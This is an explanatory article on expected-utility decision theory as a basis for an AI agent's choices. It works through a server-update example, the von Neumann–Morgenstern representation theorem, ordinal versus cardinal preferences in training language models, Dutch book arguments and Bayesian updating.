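# Expected-utility decision theory as a method for choosing an AI system's actions

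## What an expected-utility agent computes

Expected-utility theory describes how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its central rule is to give each possible result a number for how good it is, multiply that number by the result's probability, add up the products for each available action, and take the action with the highest total. Economists use the theory to model buyers and investors, and philosophers debate it as a standard of rationality. In artificial intelligence, it is used to design programs that act under uncertainty, and it is a common starting point for arguments about how very capable systems would behave. In all these fields, an *agent* is whatever does the choosing, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software.

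### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose an AI agent looks after a server, and a software update has just come out. The agent can install the update tonight or postpone it. The update is either sound or faulty, and the agent puts the chance of a fault at 20%.

The *actions* are the agent's options, here installing the update and postponing it. The *states* are the ways the world might be that affect the result but that the agent does not control. Here, the update is either sound or faulty. An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. The action and the state together determine the outcome, so the problem can be written as a table.

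| | Update is sound (probability 0.8) | Update is faulty (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Install tonight | New version works: utility 100 | Server goes down: utility 0 |
| Postpone | Old version keeps running: utility 70 | Old version keeps running: utility 70 |

Correct arithmetic can't fix mistakes made in setting up the table. *One-Off Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists the theory's assumptions: the agent knows which actions it can carry out, a probability distribution over outcomes describes the effect of each action, and utilities express the agent's preferences. If the agent could also try the update on a spare machine first, but the table has no row for that option, the rule will never recommend it.

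The description of an outcome must also include everything that affects its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone buying either cocoa or lemonade for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is too coarse to count as an outcome because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the description has to include the weather. Likewise, if the server's agent cares whether a human approved the installation, then "new version works, with approval" and "new version works, without approval" are separate outcomes and may have different utilities.

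### The formula

Write *a* for an action and *o* for an outcome. The expected utility of an action is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. The rule is to choose the action with the highest EU, or any one of the best if several tie. For the update:

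EU(install) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

EU(postpone) = 1 × 70 = 70

So the agent installs. The 80 is an average and not a forecast: tonight will end at 100 or at 0.

If the chance of a fault is *p*, installing scores 100 × (1 − *p*), which is higher than the 70 for postponing as long as *p* is below 0.3. At 30% the two actions tie, and above that the agent should postpone. An agent that estimates the risk at 20% when the evidence supports 28% still makes the right choice, but one that estimates 28% when the evidence supports 32% makes the wrong choice, even though its error is smaller.

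The choice also depends on how far apart the utilities are, not only on their order. If the utility of postponing rises from 70 to 85, a working new version is still best and a dead server still worst, but postponing has a higher expected utility than installing, 85 to 80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With utilities of 10 for staying dry and unencumbered, 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, which keep the same order, leaving it at home does, 4.4 to 4.

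So the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If the agent's utilities of 0, 70 and 100 are converted as if from Celsius to Fahrenheit, they become 32, 158 and 212. Installing then scores 176 and postponing scores 158, so the agent still chooses to install. The choice stays the same whenever every utility is multiplied by the same positive number and the same constant is added to each. Because this rescaling can change the ratios between utilities, "this outcome is twice as good as that one" has no meaning on such a scale. The 70 means that the agent would be indifferent between postponing and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, which is why the choice flips when installing's chance of the worst outcome reaches 30%.

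*Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's lecture slides for an AI course at Berkeley, contrasts averaging with worst-case planning, in which only the order of outcomes matters. A worst-case planner compares a dead server with an old version that still runs, so it postpones the update however small the chance of a fault. It does not need to measure utilities, but it treats a one-in-a-million fault like a one-in-two fault.

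The formula doesn't restrict what the utilities measure. They need not track money, pleasure or the agent's own interests; an agent can give its highest utility to an outcome that benefits somebody else. The probabilities can be the agent's degrees of confidence, objective chances, or the degrees of confidence that the evidence supports. In most of what follows, they are the agent's own degrees of confidence. The agent's *world model* consists of these probabilities and its predictions about what each action would lead to.

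### From gambling stakes to AI textbooks

The expected-utility rule grew out of a 1654 letter from Blaise Pascal to Pierre Fermat, which proposed splitting the pot of an unfinished game by giving each gambler the average amount he stood to win. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces how the rule developed from there. Average winnings proved a poor guide, because a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite average payout, yet hardly anyone would pay much for a ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of a person's wealth instead, since extra money matters less to people the more they have. (For someone who owns nothing else, the infinite lottery is then worth $2.) Bernoulli still assumed that everyone has the same utility function. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, who wanted a way to measure degrees of belief,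 showed how to infer both a person's probabilities and her values from her preferences among gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries (sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each) obey certain axioms, some utility function represents the agent as maximising its average. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases in which the agent is not given the probabilities.

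AI researchers took up the theory in earnest some decades later. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveyed what it could do for problems of representation and inference in AI. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), introduced the rational agent as one that does the right thing, which is, to a first approximation, whatever makes the agent most successful. Haddawy's *Introduction to This Special Issue* (1999) reported a five-year surge of interest in such methods. Russell and Song's slides now teach the rule as "maximum expected utility".

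### Three claims that share a name

"The agent maximises expected utility" can be a claim about how a program works internally, how good its choices are, or what it will do. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

A programmer can write the expected-utility rule as a loop. *Rational decisions*, a set of course slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes such a loop for a small robot. The program reads the battery gauge, the velocity gauge and the GPS. For every combination of motor power and turning angle, it infers how probable each battery level and position would be a moment later, and computes the expected utility of the result. Then it carries out the combination with the highest expected utility. Whether a given program works this way depends on its code.

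As a standard of rational choice, the rule applies to decisions regardless of how they were made. Both sets of slides use the example of a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe. The table stores a good move for each position and contains no utilities or probabilities, but a player who follows it fully meets the standard. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, the theory offers a way to assess the results of decision procedures and does not propose a procedure. An AI system can therefore be an expected-utility maximiser even if its code contains no utility function.

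The standard also has a strict and a lenient version, as Buchak points out. The strict version requires an agent to maximise the average of the utility function it actually has, while the lenient version requires only that its choices fit *some* utility function. Suppose the server's operators intend the utilities 100, 0 and 70, but the agent postpones whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. Its choices fit a utility of 90 for postponing, so they pass the lenient test even though they do not follow the operators' intended utilities. This difference matters for AI because the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage concern the lenient version.

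Whether this is the right standard is disputed. The companion encyclopedia entry *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends). It also lists four challenges to the claim that the theory covers all rational preferences: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

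As a description of behaviour, the rule is an empirical claim, and it mispredicts human decisions in many real situations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility points out, this does not settle how people *should* decide. Likewise, a proof that a rational agent would maximise expected utility does not show that a particular trained system does.

A looser use of the description is to infer an agent's values and beliefs from its behaviour. An observer can learn very little from one choice. If the agent installs the update, it might expect a fault with probability 20% and value postponing at 70, or it might expect a fault with probability 50% and value postponing at 40. The observer can distinguish these possibilities only from a pattern of choices.

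Even a pattern of choices can mislead an observer who is free to redescribe the outcomes. Buchak borrows a case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather go sightseeing in Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, which bores him. But offered home or the mountains, he picks the mountains, because staying home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle, and no utility function can represent circular preferences. The circle disappears if "staying home when the alternative was Rome" and "staying home when the alternative was mountaineering" count as different outcomes. That seems fair in Maurice's case, since he cares about the difference. But if the observer could always split outcomes this way, no behaviour could conflict with the theory, and the observer could predict nothing from the claim that an agent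 maximises expected utility. Most philosophers therefore accept some limit on when two outcomes count as different, but they disagree about whether the limit should depend on what the agent cares about or on what it would be reasonable to care about.

### Where an AI system gets its values and its world model

In the textbook account, people supply the utilities. Russell and Song tell their students that designers "hard-wire" them and let the behaviour emerge. For the update, an engineer would type in 100, 0 and 70. The engineer can also build the world model by hand, listing the states and taking the 20% from a log of how earlier releases fared. Operators can then inspect every number and, if they dislike the agent's decision, find the one that led to it.

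Writing such numbers down becomes impractical when the outcomes are as varied as the possible answers to a question. In reinforcement learning, the system instead learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers may program the reward, like points in a game, or train a separate network to provide it. To train the network, people compare pairs of outputs, and the network learns to predict which of the two they would favour. Its score then serves as the reward. A system can also learn its world model by predicting what it will observe after each action. The reward shapes the agent during training, but the finished system commonly runs without using it, so the reward is not automatically the agent's utility function. The system's later choices may maximise the average of that reward, or of something that merely went along with it in training.

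When a large language model runs a server, its values and world model are implicit in the trained network. Nobody specified a utility for a dead server or stored the probability of a fault in a labelled variable. The model may write "there is roughly a 20% risk" before it acts, but its choices may reflect a different probability. Attributing utilities to such a system uses the expected-utility rule as a description, so the claim needs evidence that the description fits the system.

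### What "consistent" means

Decision theorists require an agent to be consistent, meaning only that its choices fit together as if it had made them all with one set of values and one set of beliefs. Suppose the server's agent installs an update on Monday that it thinks has a 25% chance of a fault. On Tuesday, with the same things at stake, it postpones an update that it thinks has a 20% chance. No utilities that rank a working server above a dead one can produce both choices. The arguments that an agent ought to avoid such patterns are mostly based on the losses they can cause, through trades that leave the agent poorer (money pumps) or bets that are sure to lose (Dutch books).

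Buchak compares this standard with logic, which can show that a person's beliefs contradict one another but not that the evidence supports them. Decision theory likewise tests preferences only for consistency, which she divides into three requirements: the agent's preferences among outcomes must be consistent, its views about which events are likelier must be consistent, and its preferences among actions must follow from the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which does not address whether the agent's desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable.

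Consistency is a minimal requirement, which an agent can meet with harmful goals or false beliefs. Suppose a saboteur's agent assigns 100 to a dead server, 0 to a working new version and 70 to postponing. It will postpone each night until an update has more than a 70% chance of a fault, then install that one, and its choices will be consistent. An agent with the operators' own values is also consistent if it is sure every update is safe and keeps installing releases that in fact fail half the time.

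## How consistent preferences yield a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from an agent's preferences between lotteries, whereas an engineer who types in utilities of 100, 0 and 70 starts with the numbers and derives preferences from them.

The usual version of their theorem concerns a finite list of outcomes and every possible lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. It assumes that the agent multiplies nested chances through, so that a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a dead server counts as a 25% chance. The theorem is then as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number such that, for any lotteries *L* and *M*,

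*L* is at least as good as *M* exactly when EU(*L*) ≥ EU(*M*),

where EU is the average of *u* weighted by probability. Decision theorists call this a *representation theorem*, because the numbers represent the preferences. The mathematics is not in doubt: Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised it for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The disputes are about the axioms, and about what the theorem implies for real agents.

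### The four axioms

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose the server's agent has to lose either an hour of customer orders or the addresses of twenty customers. If it is exactly indifferent, reducing the first loss to 59 minutes of orders must make it prefer that loss. If it still prefers neither, it has a preferential gap rather than indifference, which a later section discusses.

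Whether Completeness is a reasonable demand depends on what a preference is. Many economists equate preferences with choices, so on their view a program that always outputs some choice automatically satisfies Completeness. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and many of them see no reason why an agent must have a judgement about every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory asks, for example, whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A common weaker requirement, due to Richard Jeffrey, lets an agent leave some pairs unranked as long as it could rank them all without violating the other requirements.

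*Transitivity* requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A coding assistant could easily violate this when choosing between software libraries. If it compares A and B on speed, B and C on security, and C and A on documentation, it may prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. No utility function can represent these preferences, because B would need a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C.

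*Independence* requires that, for any lotteries X, Y and Z and any probability *p* above zero, the agent ranks "X with probability *p*, otherwise Z" against "Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z" the same way it ranks X against Y. In the update example, the agent prefers installing to postponing. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that a power cut will kill the server tonight whatever the agent does. Installing then leads to a dead server with probability 60%, and postponing with probability 50%. An agent that switches to postponing because 60% looks too high violates Independence. If the power fails, its choice makes no difference, and if the power stays on, it faces the original choice, in which it preferred to install. People often violate Independence, and a later section covers rules for risk that allow it.

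*Continuity* requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then some probability *p* makes the agent indifferent between Y and a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. An engineer might break this axiom on purpose by having the agent treat a leak of the customer database as infinitely worse than anything else. The agent would then choose the action with the lowest risk of a leak and consider everything else only to break ties. If installing the update raised that risk by one in a trillion, the agent would postpone, however good the new version was. People sometimes claim to have preferences like this about their own lives. Many would refuse a gamble between death and gaining $10 at any odds, yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, as the same encyclopedia entry points out.

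### Constructing the numbers

The proof builds the utility function from questions that someone could put to the agent. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, a textbook appendix, starts by picking out a best and a worst outcome. Completeness and Transitivity guarantee that they exist, because together they put the outcomes in a single order, possibly with ties. For the update, the best outcome is a working new version and the worst is a dead server. (An agent that is indifferent among all outcomes can simply give them all the same number.)

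When two gambles have only the best and worst outcomes as prizes, Independence ensures that the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome. For example, gambles with an 80% and a 70% chance of the best outcome can both give the best outcome in 70 cases out of 100 and the worst in 20. They differ only in the other 10, where the 80% gamble gives the best outcome and the 70% gamble gives the worst. By Independence, the 90 shared cases are irrelevant, so the agent must prefer the 80% gamble.

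The old version, which keeps running if the agent postpones, lies between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the agent would rather postpone than take a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, but would take the gamble if the chance of the best outcome were 90%. Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent at some probability in between, and there is only one such probability because the agent prefers higher chances of the best outcome to lower ones. That probability is the utility of the old version. Here the agent is indifferent at 70%, so postponing has a utility of 0.7, or 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. If it had been indifferent at 5%, it would have considered the old version only slightly better than a dead server.

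The remaining task is to show that averaging these numbers gives the right ranking for every lottery. Suppose the agent has a third action, a staged rollout. It has a 50% chance of ending with a working new version, a 40% chance of leaving the old version in place and a 10% chance of killing the server. Since the agent is indifferent between the old version and the 70% gamble, Independence allows the gamble to replace the old version inside this lottery without making the lottery better or worse. The 40% chance of the old version then becomes a 28% chance of the best outcome and a 12% chance of the worst. Altogether, the staged rollout is exactly as good as a 78% chance of the best outcome and a 22% chance of the worst. Its expected utility is the same number:

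0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.1 × 0 = 78

By the same replacement, every lottery is as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Of two such gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome, so by Transitivity it also prefers the corresponding lottery. It therefore ranks installing (80) above the staged rollout (78), and the staged rollout above postponing (70).

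Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by the average of some *u* satisfies all the axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the difference between their averages but cannot reverse it, so Independence holds. As the chance of the better prize in a gamble rises from 0 to 1, the average passes through every value between the utilities of the two prizes, so Continuity holds. An agent that violates any of the axioms therefore has no such utility function, unless an observer redescribes the outcomes.

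### Scale, zero point and other agents

The construction allows any numbers for the worst and best outcomes, provided the best gets the higher one, so a rescaling like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves every choice the same. By the theorem, only rescalings of this kind do so. Squaring the utilities 0, 70 and 100, for example, keeps their order and gives 0, 4,900 and 10,000, but an agent with the new utilities would be indifferent between postponing and a 49% chance of the best outcome, instead of a 70% chance.

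Moving the zero point changes the ratios of utilities but not the ratios of *differences* between them. On every permissible scale, the utility gap between a dead server and the old version is 7/3 times the gap between the old version and the new one.

The utilities of different agents have no common unit. Suppose one agent runs the server, another runs the database, and both want the same maintenance slot. If the conflict is settled by adding up their utilities, rescaling the database agent's utilities from 0–100 to 0–1,000 makes them count ten times as much in the total, although neither agent's preferences have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility compares equating one person's utility of 10 with another's to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving.

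An AI system that adds up the utilities of many people therefore needs a further assumption about how to compare those utilities. Its designers could set everyone's best outcome to 1 and everyone's worst to 0, but that amounts to a judgement about how much each person's wishes should count. The theorem doesn't justify this judgement, because two people with identical preferences may still differ in how much is at stake for them. The worst outcome may be torment for one person and a mild disappointment for the other.

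### Money and the shape of utility

When outcomes are amounts of money, the shape of the utility function represents the agent's attitude to financial risk. Daniel Bernoulli argued that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, so the expected gain is 1,000 ducats for both men.

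One utility function can give both answers. Suppose utility is the square root of total wealth. If the pauper owns exactly 9,000 ducats, keeping them has a utility of about 94.9. Buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20,000, or about 70.7, so he should refuse. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he doesn't buy the ticket. If he buys it, he ends up with either 991,000 or 1,011,000 ducats, and his expected utility is about 1,000.5, so he should buy.

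The square root curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so losing a given sum lowers utility by more than winning the same sum raises it. An agent with such a curve is *risk-averse* about money, meaning it prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average payout. An agent whose utility is a straight line cares only about the average payout, and one whose curve gets steeper prefers the gamble. A company could therefore make its purchasing agent cautious with money and still have it maximize expected utility. But under the theorem, the agent can't be cautious about utility itself, because a gamble with an expected utility of 80 is exactly as good as an outcome with a utility of 80.

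### Why rankings are not enough

When outcomes are certain and finite in number, Completeness and Transitivity are enough to produce a utility function. This function is *ordinal*, which means that only the order of its numbers matters. Geologists' scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal: topaz scores higher than talc (8 versus 1) because it scratches talc, but the difference of 7 means nothing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern function is *cardinal*, which means that the sizes of the differences matter too.

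Averaging ordinal utilities gives arbitrary results. Suppose one coin toss decides between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another decides between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if only the order matters, the top outcome could equally be numbered 10. The averages are then 3 and 5, and the second toss looks better. This is also why the two sets of utilities in the umbrella example led to opposite choices even though they had the same order.

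Developers face the same problem when they train language models on people's comparisons of two responses to a prompt, because the comparisons record which response people preferred but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training algorithm that relies only on such comparisons is guaranteed to select the model the developer would most prefer.

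The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the more accurate answer to a medical question and the other writes the better email. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but they prefer different models because one cares more about the medical question and the other about the email. Since their comparisons are identical, the algorithm selects the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

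Whitfill and Slocum also applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to preferences between whole models. The axioms hold if and only if a developer ranks models by adding up the average reward of their responses to each prompt. The reward's zero point can differ between prompts, but its unit must be the same for all of them. Comparing responses to one prompt at a time cannot establish this common unit. Even gambles between responses to a single prompt would only produce a separate scale for that prompt, and relating these scales poses the same problem as comparing two agents' utilities.

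Existing methods estimate how much better one response is than another by assuming that larger improvements win comparisons more often. Whitfill and Slocum object that removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every comparison, although the second improvement matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so how often each response would win is unknown.

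Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They proved that training will select the preferred model, given enough of this data. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person answering. Bernoulli rejected that assumption, but it is less of a problem for small sums because the utility curve is nearly straight over them.

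Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 such amounts from five people. In one experiment, the labelers also said which of two models they preferred overall, which was feasible because the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 trials, compared with 83.29% for training on comparisons. The two methods usually agreed, but in the 48 trials where they disagreed, the amounts were right 91.67% of the time and the comparisons 33.33%. This advantage may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

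They also trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each kind of data.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the amount people would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
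| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts was no better overall at picking the preferred response, but it did better where people cared more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The differences were small and had no error bars, the model was weak, and the labelers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a shared test set. The proof that comparisons can leave out necessary information is more reliable than the estimate of how much this matters in practice.

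### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that some function fits an agent's preferences, but other descriptions fit them equally well, so it does not show that the agent computes utilities. Suppose a program stores 0, 4,900 and 10,000 for the three outcomes of the update, and ranks actions by averaging the square roots of those numbers. It makes the same choices as a program that stores 0, 70 and 100 and averages them directly. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell which numbers the program stores, or whether it stores any.

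Philosophers have used representation theorems to argue that rational agents maximise expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, the argument also needs the premises that the axioms are requirements of rationality and that an agent whose preferences *can* be represented by certain utilities and probabilities really has those utilities and probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), among others, criticise the second premise. A defender can reply that having a utility function just means having the corresponding preferences. That makes the premise true by definition, but then the utilities no longer explain why the agent has those preferences. An engineer who writes utilities into a program can explain its preferences by pointing to the code.

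The theorem also does not show that any agent must obey the axioms. A trained system may break them, so researchers who fit utilities to language models have to test for violations. A later section reports what they found. Any test covers only a small sample of the possible lotteries, while the theorem covers preferences over all of them.

Reasons to obey the axioms must come from elsewhere, such as the losses that violations can cause. A separate argument supports expected utility directly, based on long-run averages. If the server's agent faces the same decision about a thousand updates, and faults occur independently, installing will almost certainly average close to 80 per update, against 70 for postponing. The argument is weaker when a decision comes up only once, or when the results are linked. If all thousand updates contain the same faulty component, they may all fail together, and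 the average will then be far from 80.

Finally, the theorem takes the probabilities as given, as in a lottery with known odds. The server's agent isn't given any, so it has to estimate them by judging whether tonight's update resembles the earlier releases in its log.

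## How consistent beliefs yield probabilities

Suppose the server's agent estimates its two possibilities separately. It believes to degree 0.3 that tonight's update is faulty, based on a log of earlier releases, and to degree 0.8 that the update is sound, based on the developer's good reputation. Either number might be reasonable alone, but they add up to more than 1, which can cost the agent money.

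Suppose an agent's degree of belief is 0.3 that an update is faulty and 0.8 that it is sound. One ticket pays 1 if the update is faulty, and another pays 1 if it is sound. If the agent will pay a ticket's expected payout, it will pay 0.30 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 1.10, gets back 1 and loses 0.10 for certain. The seller doesn't need to know anything about the update. If the agent's degrees of belief were 0.1 and 0.8, the seller could instead buy both tickets from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1.

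### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The two tickets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own degrees of belief but together guarantee it a loss. The basic rules of probability are that no degree of belief is below 0 or above 1, that a certain truth gets 1, and that the degree of belief in "A or B" is the sum of the degrees for A and for B when the two can't both be true. The Dutch book theorem states that if an agent's degrees of belief break any of these rules, some set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees it a loss.

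The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each rule, how to construct bets that guarantee a loss for an agent that breaks it. An agent that believes something to degree 1.2 will pay 1.20 for a ticket that pays at most 1. An agent that believes something certain to be true only to degree 0.9 will sell a ticket on it for 0.90 and is sure to owe 1. For the addition rule, suppose a fault could be in the network code or the database code but not in both, and the agent believes each possibility to degree 0.1 but "one or the other" to degree 0.3. It will buy the combined ticket for 0.30 and sell the two separate ones for 0.10 each. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the agent loses 0.10.

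Avoiding a guaranteed loss is a good reason to follow the rules only if following them protects the agent. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's degrees of belief obey the rules, no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss. Each bet has an average payoff of zero by the agent's own probabilities, so the whole set does too. A set that lost money in every possible case would have an average below zero.

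### Why an agent that never bets should care

An agent can avoid the loss by refusing to buy the tickets, and it may have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with its beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. A careless bookmaker might also take the wrong side of every bet, giving the inconsistent agent a sure profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". So a disposition to bet is not the same as a belief, and the mere possibility of a sure loss doesn't prove that the beliefs are irrational.

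Frank Ramsey, who first mentioned the Dutch book in 1926, suggested a reply that doesn't depend on anyone losing money. He wrote that if a person's degrees of belief broke the rules of probability, their choices would depend on how the options were presented. Together, the two tickets guarantee a payment of 1, but the agent values them at a total of 1.10 when it considers them one at a time.

The same problem can arise without tickets. With degrees of belief of 0.8 and 0.3, installing scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 80 and postponing scores a certain 70, so the agent installs. Subtracting 200 from every utility should make no difference, because the zero point is arbitrary. But installing then scores 0.8 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−200) = −140 and postponing scores −130, so the agent postpones. The agent can't avoid the problem by declining to choose, because leaving the old version in place is postponing.

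This reply still assumes that degrees of belief guide choices through expected value. The assumption is true by construction for a program that multiplies its probabilities by its utilities. It may be false for a language model that writes "20% risk" and then acts without using the number. A later section covers tests of whether such models' probabilities are consistent.

Another problem is that the rules require an agent to be certain of every logical truth, including those it has no way of working out. If it can't tell whether some 300-digit number is prime, a degree of belief of 0.5 may be the sensible response to its evidence, but a bookmaker who has done the calculation can exploit the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests treating consistency as one ideal that a limited agent may have to trade off against others.

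### Updating on a test result

Suppose the agent can test the update before deciding. The test is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a fault. The agent again gives a fault a probability of 20%. Its *prior* probabilities (those it has before seeing the result) are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update is faulty | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Update is sound | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
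| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1 |

If the alarm sounds, only the first column is still possible. Faults make up 0.18 of its 0.26, so the chance of a fault rises to about 69%. If there is no alarm, it falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%. In symbols,

P(fault | alarm) = P(fault and alarm) / P(alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm).

The last expression is Bayes' rule, and philosophers call revising beliefs this way *conditionalization*. When a test that is right 90% of the time raises an alarm, the chance of a fault is still well below 90%, because most updates are sound and false alarms are therefore fairly common.

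The Dutch book theorem does not establish this rule. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking first pointed out in 1967 that an agent can switch to any probabilities after the alarm without exposing itself to a Dutch book, as long as the new ones also obey the rules of probability. David Lewis supplied the missing argument, using bets placed at two different times. Suppose the agent plans to move only to 50% after an alarm, and a bookmaker knows this. Before the test, he sells the agent three tickets at prices the agent considers fair.

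| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| Pays $13 if there is an alarm and a fault | 0.18 × $13 = $2.34 |
| Pays $9 if there is no alarm | 0.74 × $9 = $6.66 |
| Pays $2.50 if there is an alarm | 0.26 × $2.50 = $0.65 |

The agent has now spent $9.65. If there is no alarm, it collects $9. If there is an alarm, it collects $2.50 from the third ticket, and the bookmaker offers to buy back the first. The agent now gives a fault a probability of 50%, so it accepts $6.50, which brings the total it has received to $9. Either way it loses 65 cents. If it planned to overreact to the alarm instead, the bookmaker would reverse the bets.

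The bookmaker has to know the agent's plan in advance, because he uses the 50% to set the third ticket. As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the argument therefore counts only against committing to some other rule beforehand. The bookmaker cannot design these bets against an agent that has no fixed plan and simply reacts to the alarm when it comes. For this reason, *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states Lewis's conclusion as a norm about how an agent should *plan* to update. The restriction matters less for a program whose updating rule is fixed in its code, since anyone who can read the code can calculate the prices.

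Bayes' rule also needs adjusting for some kinds of evidence. If the agent had given an alarm zero probability, the formula would divide by zero. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* proves both theorems for a rule that covers many cases of evidence with prior probability zero. If the test's output is garbled and the agent is only 80% sure there was an alarm, Richard Jeffrey's generalisation takes a weighted average of the fault probabilities with and without an alarm: 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 2.7%, or about 56%.

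### Deriving beliefs and values from choices

Dutch book arguments assume that an agent already has degrees of belief and values money in a simple way. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory assumes neither and starts instead from the agent's preferences among all possible actions, where an action is anything that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from these preferences.

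The probabilities come from the agent's preferences between bets on different events. If the agent would rather win a prize when the update is faulty than win the same prize when a coin lands heads three times in a row, it considers a fault more likely than three heads. Longer runs of tosses can turn such comparisons into numbers. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and if the agent doesn't care which sequence its prize depends on, each has a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose the agent prefers a bet on a fault to a bet on a set of 204 sequences, but prefers a bet on a set of 205 to a bet on a fault. Then its probability of a fault lies between 19.92% and 20.02%, and more tosses would narrow the range further. Once events have probabilities, every action amounts to a lottery, and the utilities follow much as they did for von Neumann and Morgenstern.

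Savage's central axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. If two actions have the same result whenever some event does not happen, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on what that shared result is. Suppose the hosting company may wipe the server tonight and replace it with a standard machine, in which case the agent's choice makes no difference. The quality of the standard machine should not affect whether the agent prefers installing to postponing. The principle is the counterpart of Independence for cases where probabilities are not given. People often violate it because they dislike betting on unknown odds. A later section discusses this pattern, called ambiguity aversion.

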